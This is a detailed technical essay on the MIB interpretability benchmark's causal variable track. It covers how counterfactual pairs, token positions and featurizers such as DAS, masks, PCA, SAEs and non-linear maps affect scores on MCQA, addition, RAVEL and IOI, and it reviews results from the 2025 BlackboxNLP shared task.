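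Random letters also make the questions harder for the models. Llama answers 90% of these prompts correctly, Gemma 70% and Qwen 52%. The benchmark drops any pair in which the model gets either prompt wrong, so at most about 26 of the 50 test questions for this kind of pair remain for Qwen. Even with all 50, a method with a true accuracy of 90% could easily score between 82% and 98%.

### Addition: the carry

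The causal model for addition is the school algorithm described above, and the variable to locate is the carry. The prompts come in six wordings, from "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" to "27+64=".

In the main text, Mueller and colleagues use two kinds of counterfactual in equal parts. The first is an unrelated sum. For example, the base 27+64 and the counterfactual 42+29 both have a carry of 1, so the expected output remains 91. Two random sums have the same carry about half the time. Otherwise, the intervention should raise or lower the tens part of the answer by one.

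The other kind of counterfactual changes only the ones digits. For the base 17+75, which is 92, the example is 11+71. Setting the carry to 0 in the base gives 1+7+0 = 8 for the tens and leaves the last digit at 2, so the expected output is 82. Keeping the tens digits and the last digit of the answer the same is meant to reduce unintended effects of the swap. But 82 is also the answer to 11+71, so a method would pass this pair by copying that answer. Copying the answer from an unrelated sum would usually fail.

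Mueller and colleagues give contradictory descriptions of the pairs that change only the ones digits. In the main text, they write that these pairs "do not change the carry-the-one variable", but in their example, 7+5 produces a carry and 1+1 doesn't. They also write that the pairs always require a different output, which is impossible if the carry stays the same. In the appendix, they describe pairs that introduce a carry where the base has none and remove it where the base has one.

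The "not" is probably a slip, and the baseline scores support this. If these pairs kept the carry fixed, the expected output would be the ordinary answer in about three quarters of all pairs. Patching the last token in an early layer, before it contains much information about the sum, would then score about 75%, but full-vector patching never scores above 45%.

Mueller and colleagues also don't make clear how they mixed the two kinds. Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that they "primarily" used random sums for the baselines. If half the pairs were like 17+75 and 11+71, copying the finished answer in the last layer should score at least 50%, slightly more than the reported maximum. The pairs used for the scores may therefore differ from the examples, or the two kinds may not be equally common.

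Llama represents a number such as 82 as a single token, while Gemma uses one token per digit. For Gemma, the evaluation generates as many tokens as the correct answer has digits and requires all of them to match.

### Cities: a smaller RAVEL

MIB keeps three of RAVEL's city attributes: country, continent and language. The causal model looks up all three for the city in the prompt, then outputs the one being queried. Each attribute is a separate variable to locate.

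Half of the counterfactual prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the counterfactual asks about the language of Tokyo. Swapping in Tokyo's continent should change the answer to "Asia", while swapping in its country or language should leave the answer as "Europe".

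For each variable, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the intervention targets. The intervention should change the answers to these prompts and leave the rest unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averaged over all the prompts is therefore close to RAVEL's Disentangle score, which is the average of its Cause and Iso scores.

The choice of intervention sites makes a bigger difference. Huang and colleagues intervened only at the end of the city's name, which usually comes before the question. Mueller and colleagues also allow the last token of the prompt, where the hidden vector can already reflect the question. A feature there might hold the answer only when the question is about continents. Swapping it would pass MIB's test without showing that the model stores the continent separately from other facts about the city.

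The two suites also handle wrong answers differently. Huang and colleagues selected the cities and templates on which their model was most accurate. Mueller and colleagues kept a much wider range of cities, on which Llama is right 66.5% of the time and Gemma 70.5%, and then dropped the individual examples that the models got wrong.

### Indirect object identification: two signals in four attention heads

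One prompt begins "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership" and ends with "Nick offered a nail to". The next word should be "John". Nick is the subject of the main clause, and John is the indirect object. A model can solve the task by finding the name that appears twice and choosing the other one.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does this and identified four attention heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, that make the model less likely to repeat the subject. These heads carry two signals, the subject's name and its position (first or second in the opening clause). Wang and colleagues didn't try to separate the two signals within the heads' outputs, which is the task in MIB.

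The causal model outputs a number instead of a word. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the causal model predicts the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Mueller and colleagues patched all four heads at once on their own data and fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

$$\text{logit difference} = 0.069 + 2.018\,P + 0.687\,T.$$

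*P* is 1 if the position in the heads matches the base prompt and −1 if it doesn't, and *T* does the same for the subject's name. Without an intervention, the prediction is 0.069 + 2.018 + 0.687 = 2.77, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of "John" over "Nick". Reversing only the position gives −1.26, or about 3.5 to 1 in favour of "Nick". Reversing only the name gives 1.40, or about 4 to 1 in favour of "John".

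The counterfactual prompts rearrange the names. In the base prompt, the subject is Nick and comes first.

| Counterfactual prompt | Subject and position | Predicted difference when swapping the position | Predicted difference when swapping the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| After John and Nick …, Nick offered … | Nick, second | −1.26 | 2.77 |
| After Nick and John …, John offered … | John, second | −1.26 | 1.40 |
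| After John and Nick …, John offered … | John, first | 2.77 | 1.40 |

Mueller and colleagues swap the descriptions of the last two rows. They write that changing only the subject of the main clause alters the name but not the position, and that also reversing the opening clause alters both. In their example prompts, which the table uses, changing only the subject alters both, and also reversing the opening clause alters the name but not the position. The error may affect only the description, because the causal model computes both variables from the prompt.

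The description of this task has other inconsistencies. In one place, Mueller and colleagues define the logit difference as the subject's logit minus the indirect object's, which would reverse every sign. A worked example in the appendix also lists a predicted difference of 3.16, but the published formula gives 2.77.

Each score is the average squared gap between the predicted difference and the one that the patched model produces:

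$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}}\big(d_{\mathcal{H}}(b,c) - d_{\mathcal{N}}(b,c)\big)^2.$$

Here *d* is the logit difference after the intervention, in the causal model 𝓗 or the language model 𝓝. If 𝓗 predicts −1.26 and the patched language model gives −0.26, the pair contributes an error of 1. "Nick" would still have a slightly higher logit than the other name, as predicted, so a test that checked only which name had the higher logit would count this as a success.

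A lower error is better, but even a perfect separation of the signals wouldn't bring it to zero, because the formula predicts the same 2.77 for every unaltered prompt, while the model's actual logit difference varies with the names, the place and the object. The error is also on a different scale from IIA, so the IOI results can't be meaningfully averaged with those of the other tasks.

### Where the methods look

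On the four tasks with an IIA score, Mueller and colleagues picked two token positions by hand. One is always the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The other is a place where the variable might appear earlier:

| Task | Second position |
|---|---|
| MCQA and ARC Easy | The letter of the right option |
| Two-digit addition | The last token of the second number |
| RAVEL cities | The last token of the city's name |

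The letter of the correct option isn't in a fixed place, so the code has to find it in each prompt. In the salmon example, it is the D in the base prompt and the C in the counterfactual that changes only the position. The intervention therefore takes features from the C in the counterfactual and inserts them at the D in the base prompt.

Each method is trained separately at every layer for each of these positions, giving 64 sites per variable in Llama (32 layers) and 52 in Gemma (26 layers). For each layer, Mueller and colleagues keep the score from the higher-scoring position. They then report the average over layers and the score at the best layer. CausalGym also takes the best position at each layer, but it searches every region of the sentence, so chance can raise its scores more.

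The search on IOI is much narrower. The baselines use only four of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which Wang and colleagues had already identified. For full-vector patching, Mueller and colleagues tested each variable on every combination of one, two or three of these heads. The other three models also solve the task almost perfectly, but nobody had identified the corresponding heads in them, so Mueller and colleagues left that to future submissions. Submissions may also use any token positions on the other tasks.

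### How many directions DAS gets

The values of *k* that Mueller and colleagues set by hand for DAS cover very different shares of the hidden vector.

| Variable | Rule for *k* | In Llama-3.1 | In Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 16 | 16 of 4,096 | 16 of 2,304 |
| Position of the right option | 16 | 16 of 4,096 | 16 of 2,304 |
| Country, continent and language | An eighth of the vector | 512 | 288 |
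| Answer letter | Half of the vector | 2,048 | 1,152 |

*k* is 32 for both IOI variables. The choice of one eighth for cities follows Huang and colleagues' experiments. Mueller and colleagues use a large subspace for the answer letter because, they say, token vectors need many dimensions.

These settings reflect different expectations about the variables. A carry has two values and a position has four, so 16 directions should be ample if the model stores them linearly. In Llama, the answer letter gets 2,048 directions, half as many as the vector has entries. Learning them means training about 8.4 million numbers, and MCQA has only about 300 training pairs. Half of the vector may also contain much besides the letter, and the pairs for the answer token don't penalize swapping that other information.

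MIB trains the masks without a sparsity penalty, so they can select any share of the vector. DAS uses a fixed half of the vector for some variables and, for others, a much smaller part than a mask might use.

### Training and test data

The split sizes vary widely between tasks.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
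| Two-digit addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| RAVEL cities | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | – |
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These are the published totals, but the methods don't always train on all of the data. For addition, RAVEL and IOI, Mueller and colleagues made one pass over 30,000 examples. That is more than IOI's 10,000 training prompts, presumably because each prompt forms a pair with each of three counterfactuals. For MCQA, they made eight passes over the 300 or so pairs. In the appendix, they give the size of the IOI test sets as 10,000, ten times the number in the table.

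IOI has the strictest separation between splits. Mueller and colleagues divided the sentence templates, first names, places and objects into four groups that don't overlap, one each for training, validation, the public test and the private test. The full collection has 43 templates, 166 names, 247 places and 319 objects. If a featurizer learned something specific to "Nick" and "John", that would not help it on the test sentences, which use other names. CausalGym's test sentences reuse the words and templates from training.

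This kind of separation is harder for addition. If both numbers run from 10 to 99, there are 8,100 possible addition problems and, with six wordings, 48,600 possible prompts. The training set contains 34,400 of them. Unless the split keeps the problems apart, almost every problem in the test set also appears in the training set in another wording. This overlap would matter a lot for a method that could memorize individual problems, but it matters less for DAS with 16 directions.

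### The leaderboard

Anyone can run a new method on the public data and submit the result to a leaderboard, where the organizers score it on the private test sets. In BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the organizers of a workshop on interpreting language models list what a submission to the causal variable track has to contain:

- a Python script that defines an invertible featurizer
- a second script that specifies the token positions where it applies
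- a folder with the trained featurizer, its trained inverse and the token positions for the prompts

Mueller and colleagues ask submitters for the trained files, rather than scores, for each combination of task and model. The organizers run the interchange interventions themselves, so teams can't change the pairs or how matches are counted.

BlackboxNLP allows two submissions a week, not counting those that fail the format checks. The limit makes it harder to tune a method by trial and error on the private data. This matters most for MCQA, where a single private question accounts for two percentage points of the score on each kind of pair.

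The featurizer can be nonlinear and as complex as a team likes, as long as it has an inverse. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may represent the carry in a form that rotations can't isolate, which a team could test by submitting a nonlinear featurizer.

The leaderboard averages a submission's results over layers, token positions and kinds of counterfactual. A submission that works very well at one layer and poorly elsewhere can therefore rank below one that is moderately good throughout, even though that one layer might be exactly where the model stores the variable. Filtering the leaderboard by task or model recalculates the averages.

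## What MIB's baselines scored, and how layer, position and counterfactuals set the ranking

Mueller and colleagues draw three conclusions from their baselines: DAS is the best method overall, masks on the raw coordinates of the hidden vector are a strong baseline, and masking SAE features works no better than masking raw coordinates. The first conclusion agrees with CausalGym and RAVEL, and researchers have started to rely on it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses DAS and cites all three suites as evidence that DAS has the highest accuracy.

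Mueller and colleagues note that DAS is the only baseline that learns its features with supervision. The masks also train on expected outputs, but they only choose among existing features. For the carry in Gemma-2, a mask over raw coordinates learns 2,304 on-off values, while DAS with 16 directions learns 36,864 numbers. For the answer letter, DAS learns about 2.7 million. DAS's lead therefore doesn't show that SAEs or principal components provide poor unsupervised features. The comparison among raw coordinates, principal components and SAE features avoids this problem because all three use the same kind of mask.

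The strong scores for raw coordinates don't necessarily mean that individual coordinates are meaningful. Without a sparsity penalty, a mask can select every coordinate, which amounts to full-vector patching, or none, so it can do well at any site where one of these extremes does. An SAE mask can't reproduce full-vector patching, because MIB keeps the base input's reconstruction error whatever the mask selects.

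### Average layer and best layer

On ARC Easy with Gemma-2, the order of the methods depends on how one summarizes the layers. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the answer token:

| Method | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 |
| Full-vector patching | 63 | 100 |

Full-vector patching is guaranteed to score 100 for the answer token at the last position after the final layer. The model's answer depends only on that vector, so replacing it with the counterfactual's vector makes the model give the counterfactual's answer. For the answer token, this is always the expected output, because MIB keeps only prompts that the model gets right. The score therefore doesn't show where the model works out the letter.

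DAS could in principle match it. The model's score for each letter is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries (apart from steps that don't change the order of the scores), so 26 directions would be enough to transfer the scores of all the letters. DAS has 1,152 directions here but doesn't get above 94 at any layer. The missing six points are probably due to imperfect training, since ARC Easy has over a thousand test questions, too many for chance to easily explain a gap that large.

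On the ordering variable, the same swap fails whenever the letters change. A high full-vector score must therefore come from an earlier layer, where the last token may hold the position but not yet the letter. Gemma's best full-vector score of 77 for this variable is thus more informative about location than the score of 100 for the answer token.

In the early layers, a swap can also succeed just by relabeling an option. The options have the form "D. pink", with the letter before the colour, so the vector at "D" can't depend on the colour. Overwriting that vector with the one for "F" should make the model read the option as "F. pink" and answer F, which is the expected output, even though the model hasn't yet picked out the right option at that layer.

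The relabeling should work less well in deeper layers, once attention has already copied the original letter to later tokens. Full-vector patching would then do well in early and late layers and badly in between, which would fit its average of 63. DAS has no such drop in the middle layers. It averages 88 over Gemma's 26 layers, only six points below its best layer. Since DAS trails at the layer where full-vector patching scores 100, it must lead by at least 26 points on average over the other 25.

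At some layers, swapping half of the vector works where swapping all of it fails. This may be because the whole vector also carries the position of the right option, which interferes with the letter, while DAS swaps the letter without the position. Or DAS may have found directions that push the model towards a letter through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. The average score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Control tasks with arbitrary answers, like CausalGym's, would help to tell them apart.

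Averaging over layers also assumes that a good method should find the variable at every layer. That is reasonable for a letter, which is in the prompt from the start, but less so for a carry, which the model has to compute first and may stop using once it has the answer.

### A carry that depends on the pairs

The addition results are the clearest example of how the choice of counterfactuals can produce a finding. Mueller and colleagues saw what seemed to be a carry variable in the middle layers of Llama when they used pairs built around the carry, but not when they used random pairs.

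The first set of pairs confounds the carry with the tens digit of the answer. The two prompts in each pair differ only in their ones digits, so replacing the carry with the counterfactual's should produce the same tens digit as the counterfactual's answer. A feature that encodes this tens digit therefore passes the test even if it doesn't encode the carry.

The table shows what a correct adder would output for each of four quantities the swapped feature might hold. The "ones sum" is the full sum of the two ones digits, including any ten.

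| Base and counterfactual | Ordinary answer | Carry (expected output) | Ones sum | Tens digit of the answer | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17+75 and 11+71 | 92 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 17+25 and 30+47 | 42 | 32 | 37 | 72 | 77 |
| 27+64 and 42+29 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 71 | 71 |

All four hypotheses predict 82 for the first pair, which is built around the carry. Each predicts a different answer for the second pair, which uses unrelated numbers. The third pair distinguishes the carry from the tens digit, but an intervention that does nothing also passes it.

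On random pairs, a tens-digit feature gives the right leading digits only if the tens digits of the two prompts have the same sum, which happens in about 7% of pairs if every digit from 1 to 9 is equally likely. So such a feature could appear to encode the carry perfectly on one set of pairs but almost always fail on the random ones. It would also be most likely to appear after the model has begun to assemble the answer.

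Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on random pairs. The first is that Llama has no carry variable. Any system that adds correctly must respond to whether the ones digits sum to 10 or more, but it needn't represent the carry as a separate variable. It could estimate the sum roughly, work out the last digit separately, and combine the two.

The other explanation is that the model represents the carry in a form that linear methods can't isolate. Suppose a model stores the ones sum along a single direction. The value is 12 for 17+25 and 7 for 30+47. DAS can replace the 12 with the 7, which changes the first answer from 42 to 37. It can't change only the carry, which would give 32, because the carry and the last digit share the direction.

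A non-linear featurizer could split the ones sum into a carry and a last digit, turning 12 into (1, 2) and 7 into (0, 7). Replacing the carry of 12 with the carry of 7 gives (0, 2), which converts back to a ones sum of 2. The model would then add 10, 20 and 2 and get the expected 32.

But it is debatable whether this would count as finding a carry in the model. The featurizer does the step that turns 12 into "carry 1", while the model in the example only stores the ones sum. A success with a non-linear featurizer would rule out some explanations of the failure without showing that the model itself separates the carry. (The only team to enter this track of the 2025 contest did improve on the baselines with low-dimensional and non-linear featurizers, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report.)

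I would put more weight on the random pairs than on the carry-built ones, but their failure has limits of its own.

 

The baselines tested two token positions and limited DAS to 16 directions. They would miss a carry that the model spreads over several positions or represents only in the output of a particular attention head.

### Whole heads and features of heads

On IOI, full-vector patching swaps the entire outputs of selected attention heads, while the other methods swap features of those outputs. The fitted formula for the logit difference shows how much swapping features could improve on swapping entire outputs. The third column gives the logit differences the patched model would produce if swapping all four heads transferred both signals completely.

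| Counterfactual's subject and position | Signals that change | Whole heads | Expected for position | Squared error | Expected for name | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick, second | Position | −1.26 | −1.26 | 0 | 2.77 | 16.29 |
| John, second | Both | −2.64 | −1.26 | 1.89 | 1.40 | 16.29 |
| John, first | Name | 1.40 | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.40 | 0 |

If the three kinds of pair were equally common, the mean squared error would be 1.26 for the position and 10.86 for the name. These values come from the formula, so they omit the variation between prompts, which adds to every measured error. Intervening on whole heads gives a much smaller error for the position because the position affects the logit difference about three times as much as the name does. When the name is the target, the unwanted change in position outweighs the intended effect, and leaving the heads unchanged would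 give an error of only 1.26.

Under the formula, a method that separated the two signals perfectly would reduce all six errors to 0. Using fewer heads, as the baselines do, helps full-vector patching if some heads carry more of one signal than the other. But it can't separate the signals within a head that carries both, so using features of heads has an advantage there.

### PCA with about a hundred examples

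PCA does badly on MCQA, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that it has too few training examples there. From the 110 training questions, PCA can find at most 109 components, in a space with 2,304 dimensions in Gemma and 4,096 in Llama. Adding the three counterfactual versions of every question raises the limit to only 439, or about 11% of Llama's dimensions. A mask over these components can't swap any part of the variable that lies outside them.

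ARC Easy has the same format and the same two variables as MCQA, but it has 2,251 training questions. With their counterfactuals, they supply more than enough vectors for a full set of components in either model. A weak PCA result on MCQA is therefore partly due to the size of the dataset. The mask over raw coordinates doesn't have this problem, because every coordinate is available however few examples there are. Cutting ARC Easy down to 110 questions would test this explanation directly, by showing whether PCA falls behind there as well.

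### The two RAVEL protocols

RAVEL appears in two of the three suites, but it doesn't directly test whether the ranking of methods holds up, because Mueller and colleagues changed much more than the list of attributes.

| | RAVEL as first published | Cities in MIB |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama2-7B | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| City attributes | Six | Country, continent, language |
| Sites | Last token of the city's name | The same token or the last token of the prompt |
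| Training pairs for plain DAS and DBM | Only pairs where the answer should change | Pairs where it should change and pairs where it shouldn't |
| Choice among PCA or SAE features | Sparse linear classifier | Mask trained on expected outputs |
| SAEs | Trained on sentences that mention cities | Public, general-purpose |
| SAE reconstruction error | Left out | Base input's error added back |
| Test pairs for cities | About 15,000 with new cities, 33,000 with new templates | 1,000 |

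Huang and colleagues report Disentangle scores for each attribute, so the table averages only those for the three attributes that MIB kept.

| Method | New cities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 40.1 | 34.4 |
| SAE | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| DBM | 58.1 | 48.9 |
| DAS | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| MDBM | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| MDAS | 74.6 | 67.2 |

On new templates, SAEs already matched the plain mask on raw coordinates, but on new cities they trailed it by seven points. PCA was far behind on both. The multi-task rows are the relevant comparison with MIB, though. MIB's pairs include questions whose answers should stay the same, so its DAS and DBM train on something close to the objective of MDAS and MDBM. DAS and DBM are therefore trained differently in the two suites.

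The change in how features are chosen could matter most for SAEs and PCA. On new cities, swapping the SAE features that the classifier picked for country changed the country in 70% of pairs but left the other attributes alone in only 40%. Swapping those picked for language changed the language in only 5% of pairs but left the other attributes alone in 92%. The classifier's choices seem to have swapped too much for country and too little for language. Training a mask on both kinds of pair could give a better balance. It can also keep PCA from scoring below 50, because switching off every component would already score about 50.

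Chaudhary and Geiger, and the SAEBench team, replaced the classifier with a mask, but they also changed the model and the SAEs. Their scores therefore can't show how much the mask contributed. Measuring that would require running both selection rules on the same features at the same site.

How the reconstruction error is treated seems to matter less for cities. In the original RAVEL, the swap for language passed the whole vector through the SAE, and 92% of the answers about other attributes stayed the same. Reconstruction therefore can't have spoiled more than about 8% of those answers, though it could still have weakened the intended changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested this choice separately on one of MIB's two models and found only a small effect.

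The extra site probably helps less than expected, because no counterfactual in MIB's city data asks the same question as the base prompt. At the last token of "People in Tokyo speak", predicting the next word requires "Japanese" but not "Asia", so there may be no information about the continent to transfer. For the same reason, copying the final vector guarantees success on the answer letter but doesn't work for cities. Nobody has reported how much the extra site contributes to the scores of SAEs or PCA.

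With fewer attributes, a side effect on one of them lowers the score more. A country feature that always changes the language too, but nothing else, can reach a Disentangle score of 90 with RAVEL's six attributes but only 75 with MIB's three. This makes MIB's version harder in one respect, since country and language were among the hardest attributes to separate in the original experiments. But MIB also drops the time zone, which tended to change along with the continent, and that makes the task easier.

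Huang and colleagues warn that other interpretability methods might work better on models with different architectures or training methods, and they encourage researchers to rebuild RAVEL for each new model. MIB rebuilds it for two models but uses a different protocol, so if SAEs or PCA rank differently there, the cause could be the models, the autoencoders or the rules for choosing features.

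## The 2025 shared task and later methods scored on MIB

MIB's baselines are all adaptations of existing methods, so they don't show how well a method designed for the benchmark would perform. The first outside entries came from a contest that BlackboxNLP announced on May 14, 2025, with results due on August 1. Teams could skip some tasks and models. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, but only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track.

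### Two extensions of DAS

Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two featurizers, both built on DAS. Arad and colleagues, who organized the contest, describe them briefly. Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, include reports from the three circuit teams but none from this one. The non-linear featurizer adds a small neural network to the training of DAS:

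$$m = \text{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat x = \tanh(W_d m).$$

Here *x* is the activation vector, and *W*_u and *W*_d are learned matrices. GeLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The other submission, the orthogonal non-linear projection, keeps only the tanh from this network.

Both may be less non-linear than their names suggest. Arad and colleagues write that the network operates only during training. If so, the featurizer they tested may have been linear, with the network influencing only which directions training found.

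The tanh may not affect the intervention. Suppose a rotated coordinate is 0.5 on the base input and 1.2 on the counterfactual. The tanh turns these into 0.46 and 0.83. Swapping in the 0.83 and undoing the tanh gives 1.2, which is the value DAS would have copied. The same is true of any invertible function that acts on one coordinate at a time after the rotation. A featurizer has to mix coordinates in a non-linear way before the swap to do something that DAS can't.

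The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team didn't submit that combination.

| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal projection | Non-linear featurizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
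| MCQA letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| MCQA position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| MCQA letter, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| MCQA position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

Arad and colleagues conclude that both methods bring "significant gains over DAS across tasks and models". The table supports this most clearly for cities, where the gains are 8 to 12 points. The gains on MCQA are at most 4 points, and there is no gain on the carry. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2, ARC Easy or IOI.

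A gain of 10 points on 1,000 test pairs is too large to attribute to chance. But the cities task is the only one without a private test set, so a team could have chosen its settings based on their test scores.

It is also unclear whether the non-linearity produced the gain. The two methods score almost the same on cities, although one has an extra network. Arad and colleagues describe the projections as low-dimensional, so their subspaces may be smaller than the 512 directions DAS had there. Plain DAS might have gained from a smaller subspace too. Running plain DAS with the same number of directions and the same amount of training would show how much the non-linearity adds.

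A non-linear featurizer would be most informative on the carry, but the submission with the extra network has no score there. The contest therefore hardly tested whether Llama has a carry that rotations can't isolate. There may instead be no single carry to find, and another paper in the same proceedings offers some support for this. Du, Zheng and colleagues steered a model's sums by adjusting 50 neurons that respond to particular number patterns, controlling the ones digit over 80% of the time and the tens digit nearly 70% of the time. A model that adds by combining many such patterns might never compute a carry as a separate step.

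### How a non-linear featurizer can have an exact inverse

MIB accepts any featurizer that has an inverse. This seems to exclude most neural networks, because they lose information about their input. A reversible residual network avoids the problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used this kind of network as a featurizer. In its standard form, each layer splits the vector into two halves, *u* and *v*, and computes

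$$y_1 = u + f(v), \qquad y_2 = v + g(y_1).$$

The functions *f* and *g* can be ordinary neural networks of any complexity, because the inverse only has to compute them again and subtract, without inverting either one. It first computes *v* = *y*₂ − *g*(*y*₁) and then *u* = *y*₁ − *f*(*v*).

For example, suppose *f* squares its input and *g* is zero, with the base vector (2, 1) and the counterfactual vector (1, 3) from the earlier worked example.

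1. The base features are 2 + 1² = 3 and 1, and the counterfactual features are 1 + 3² = 10 and 3.
2. Swapping the first feature gives (10, 1).
3. Converting back gives *v* = 1 and *u* = 10 − 1² = 9, so the patched vector is (9, 1).

The first feature now has its counterfactual value, and the second has kept its base value. No rotation could do this for every pair of vectors, because *u* + *v*² isn't a coordinate along any direction. However, the first entry of the patched vector is 9, compared with 2 on one prompt and 1 on the other. So a non-linear swap can move the vector much further from anything the model normally produces, which is the risk Grant and colleagues identified.

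Training works as in DAS, with the same loss on expected outputs, but adjusts *f* and *g* instead of a rotation. Adding layers or making *f* and *g* larger allows more complicated maps.

### A map that can fit almost any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom can make the test meaningless. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors.
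- At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, some invertible map gives a perfect IIA. Intuitively, each hidden vector identifies the prompt it came from, so a flexible enough map can put the value of the hypothesized variable into some features and the identity of the prompt into the rest. After the swap, the inverse can compute the answer the algorithm would give and return a hidden vector that makes the network output it. In effect, the featurizer runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result, so such a map would exist for the carry in Llama even if Llama did not compute a carry.

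The theorem shows only that these maps exist. To test whether training finds them, Sutter and colleagues first repeated the DAS experiment on the puzzle about two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the network's third layer, and this drop looks like evidence about where the network represents the two equality relations. But IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers when they used reversible networks instead. The most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

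They then studied IOI in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The variable was whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn this task. At the middle layer, the non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size.

The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training, and even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect scores only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

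Some attempts failed. In the puzzle, an algorithm that copies the first object stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small for it. More importantly, the non-linear map scored poorly on IOI when the test names differed from the training names. It had apparently learned to handle the particular names it was trained on. This is the best available answer to the objection, because it suggests that a strict enough split can expose a map that has memorized its training data, though it doesn't guarantee that every spurious map will fail.

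Restricting featurizers to rotations helps but doesn't remove the problem, as a linear map with 2,048 free directions is still powerful. Sutter and colleagues note that rotations sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may also be learning part of the task. This fits the earlier results with DAS on large random networks.

### What the benchmark would need to report

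Researchers had a very similar dispute earlier about probes. A complex probe could learn to compute a variable from the hidden vector, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Some compared each probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, and others reported accuracy alongside complexity. Both ideas would also apply to MIB.

The most direct check would be to train the same kind of featurizer on a randomly initialized copy of the model. If it scored 95% there too, a score of 95% on the trained model would be little evidence of what the trained model represents. But the matching scores wouldn't prove that the featurizer had created the variable, since a powerful featurizer might find a real variable in the trained model and build an artificial one in the random copy.

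MIB's organizers could also report the number of trained parameters in each featurizer and ask for scores at several featurizer sizes. They can already count the parameters because submissions must include the trained featurizer. Submissions don't have to include training code, which the organizers would need to run the random-network check themselves.

MIB's IOI task already tests on unseen names, but it is one of the tasks Hirlimann and colleagues skipped. Arad and colleagues themselves cite the objection and call for more controls to make sure a submission isolates something the model contains.

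### Programmable Semantic Interventions

A later method, PSI, still uses linear maps, partly because of this objection. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis learn a subspace and swap it as DAS does, but their training targets are the language model's own probabilities over a short list of possible answers, rather than the one expected output from running a high-level causal model.

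For the position of the right option, the list is the prompt's four labels in order. Suppose the model gives the fourth label a probability of 70% on the counterfactual prompt and each of the other three 5%. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.82. Training adjusts the subspace so that, after the swap, the model gives the base prompt's four labels those probabilities in the same order. DAS would instead train towards the fourth label alone.

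The researcher therefore doesn't have to write out how the model finds the answer. For the carry, however, the list for 47+28 contains 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so writing the list still requires doing the addition.

At every site, Muratore and Mathis gave PSI the same number of directions that MIB gives DAS. Matching the sizes matters because a larger subspace transfers more information and has more parameters to train. They also swapped a random subspace of the same size, which shows the IIA that size alone can produce. The table gives IIA averaged over layers, in percent.

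| Variable | Gemma-2: random | Gemma-2: DAS | Gemma-2: PSI | Llama-3.1: random | Llama-3.1: DAS | Llama-3.1: PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA letter | 19 | 95 | 94 | 16 | 94 | 98 |
| MCQA position | 33 | 77 | 76 | 33 | 77 | 80 |
| ARC Easy letter | 18 | 88 | 95 | 17 | 88 | 97 |
| ARC Easy position | 33 | 76 | 71 | 33 | 74 | 80 |
| Carry | 26 | 31 | 38 | 26 | 54 | 52 |
| Continent | 61 | 75 | 68 | 62 | 75 | 64 |
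| Country | 50 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 58 | 54 |
| Language | 55 | 62 | 59 | 56 | 63 | 60 |

On MCQA with Qwen-2.5, PSI scores 92 for the letter and 75 for the position, against 86 and 78 for DAS.

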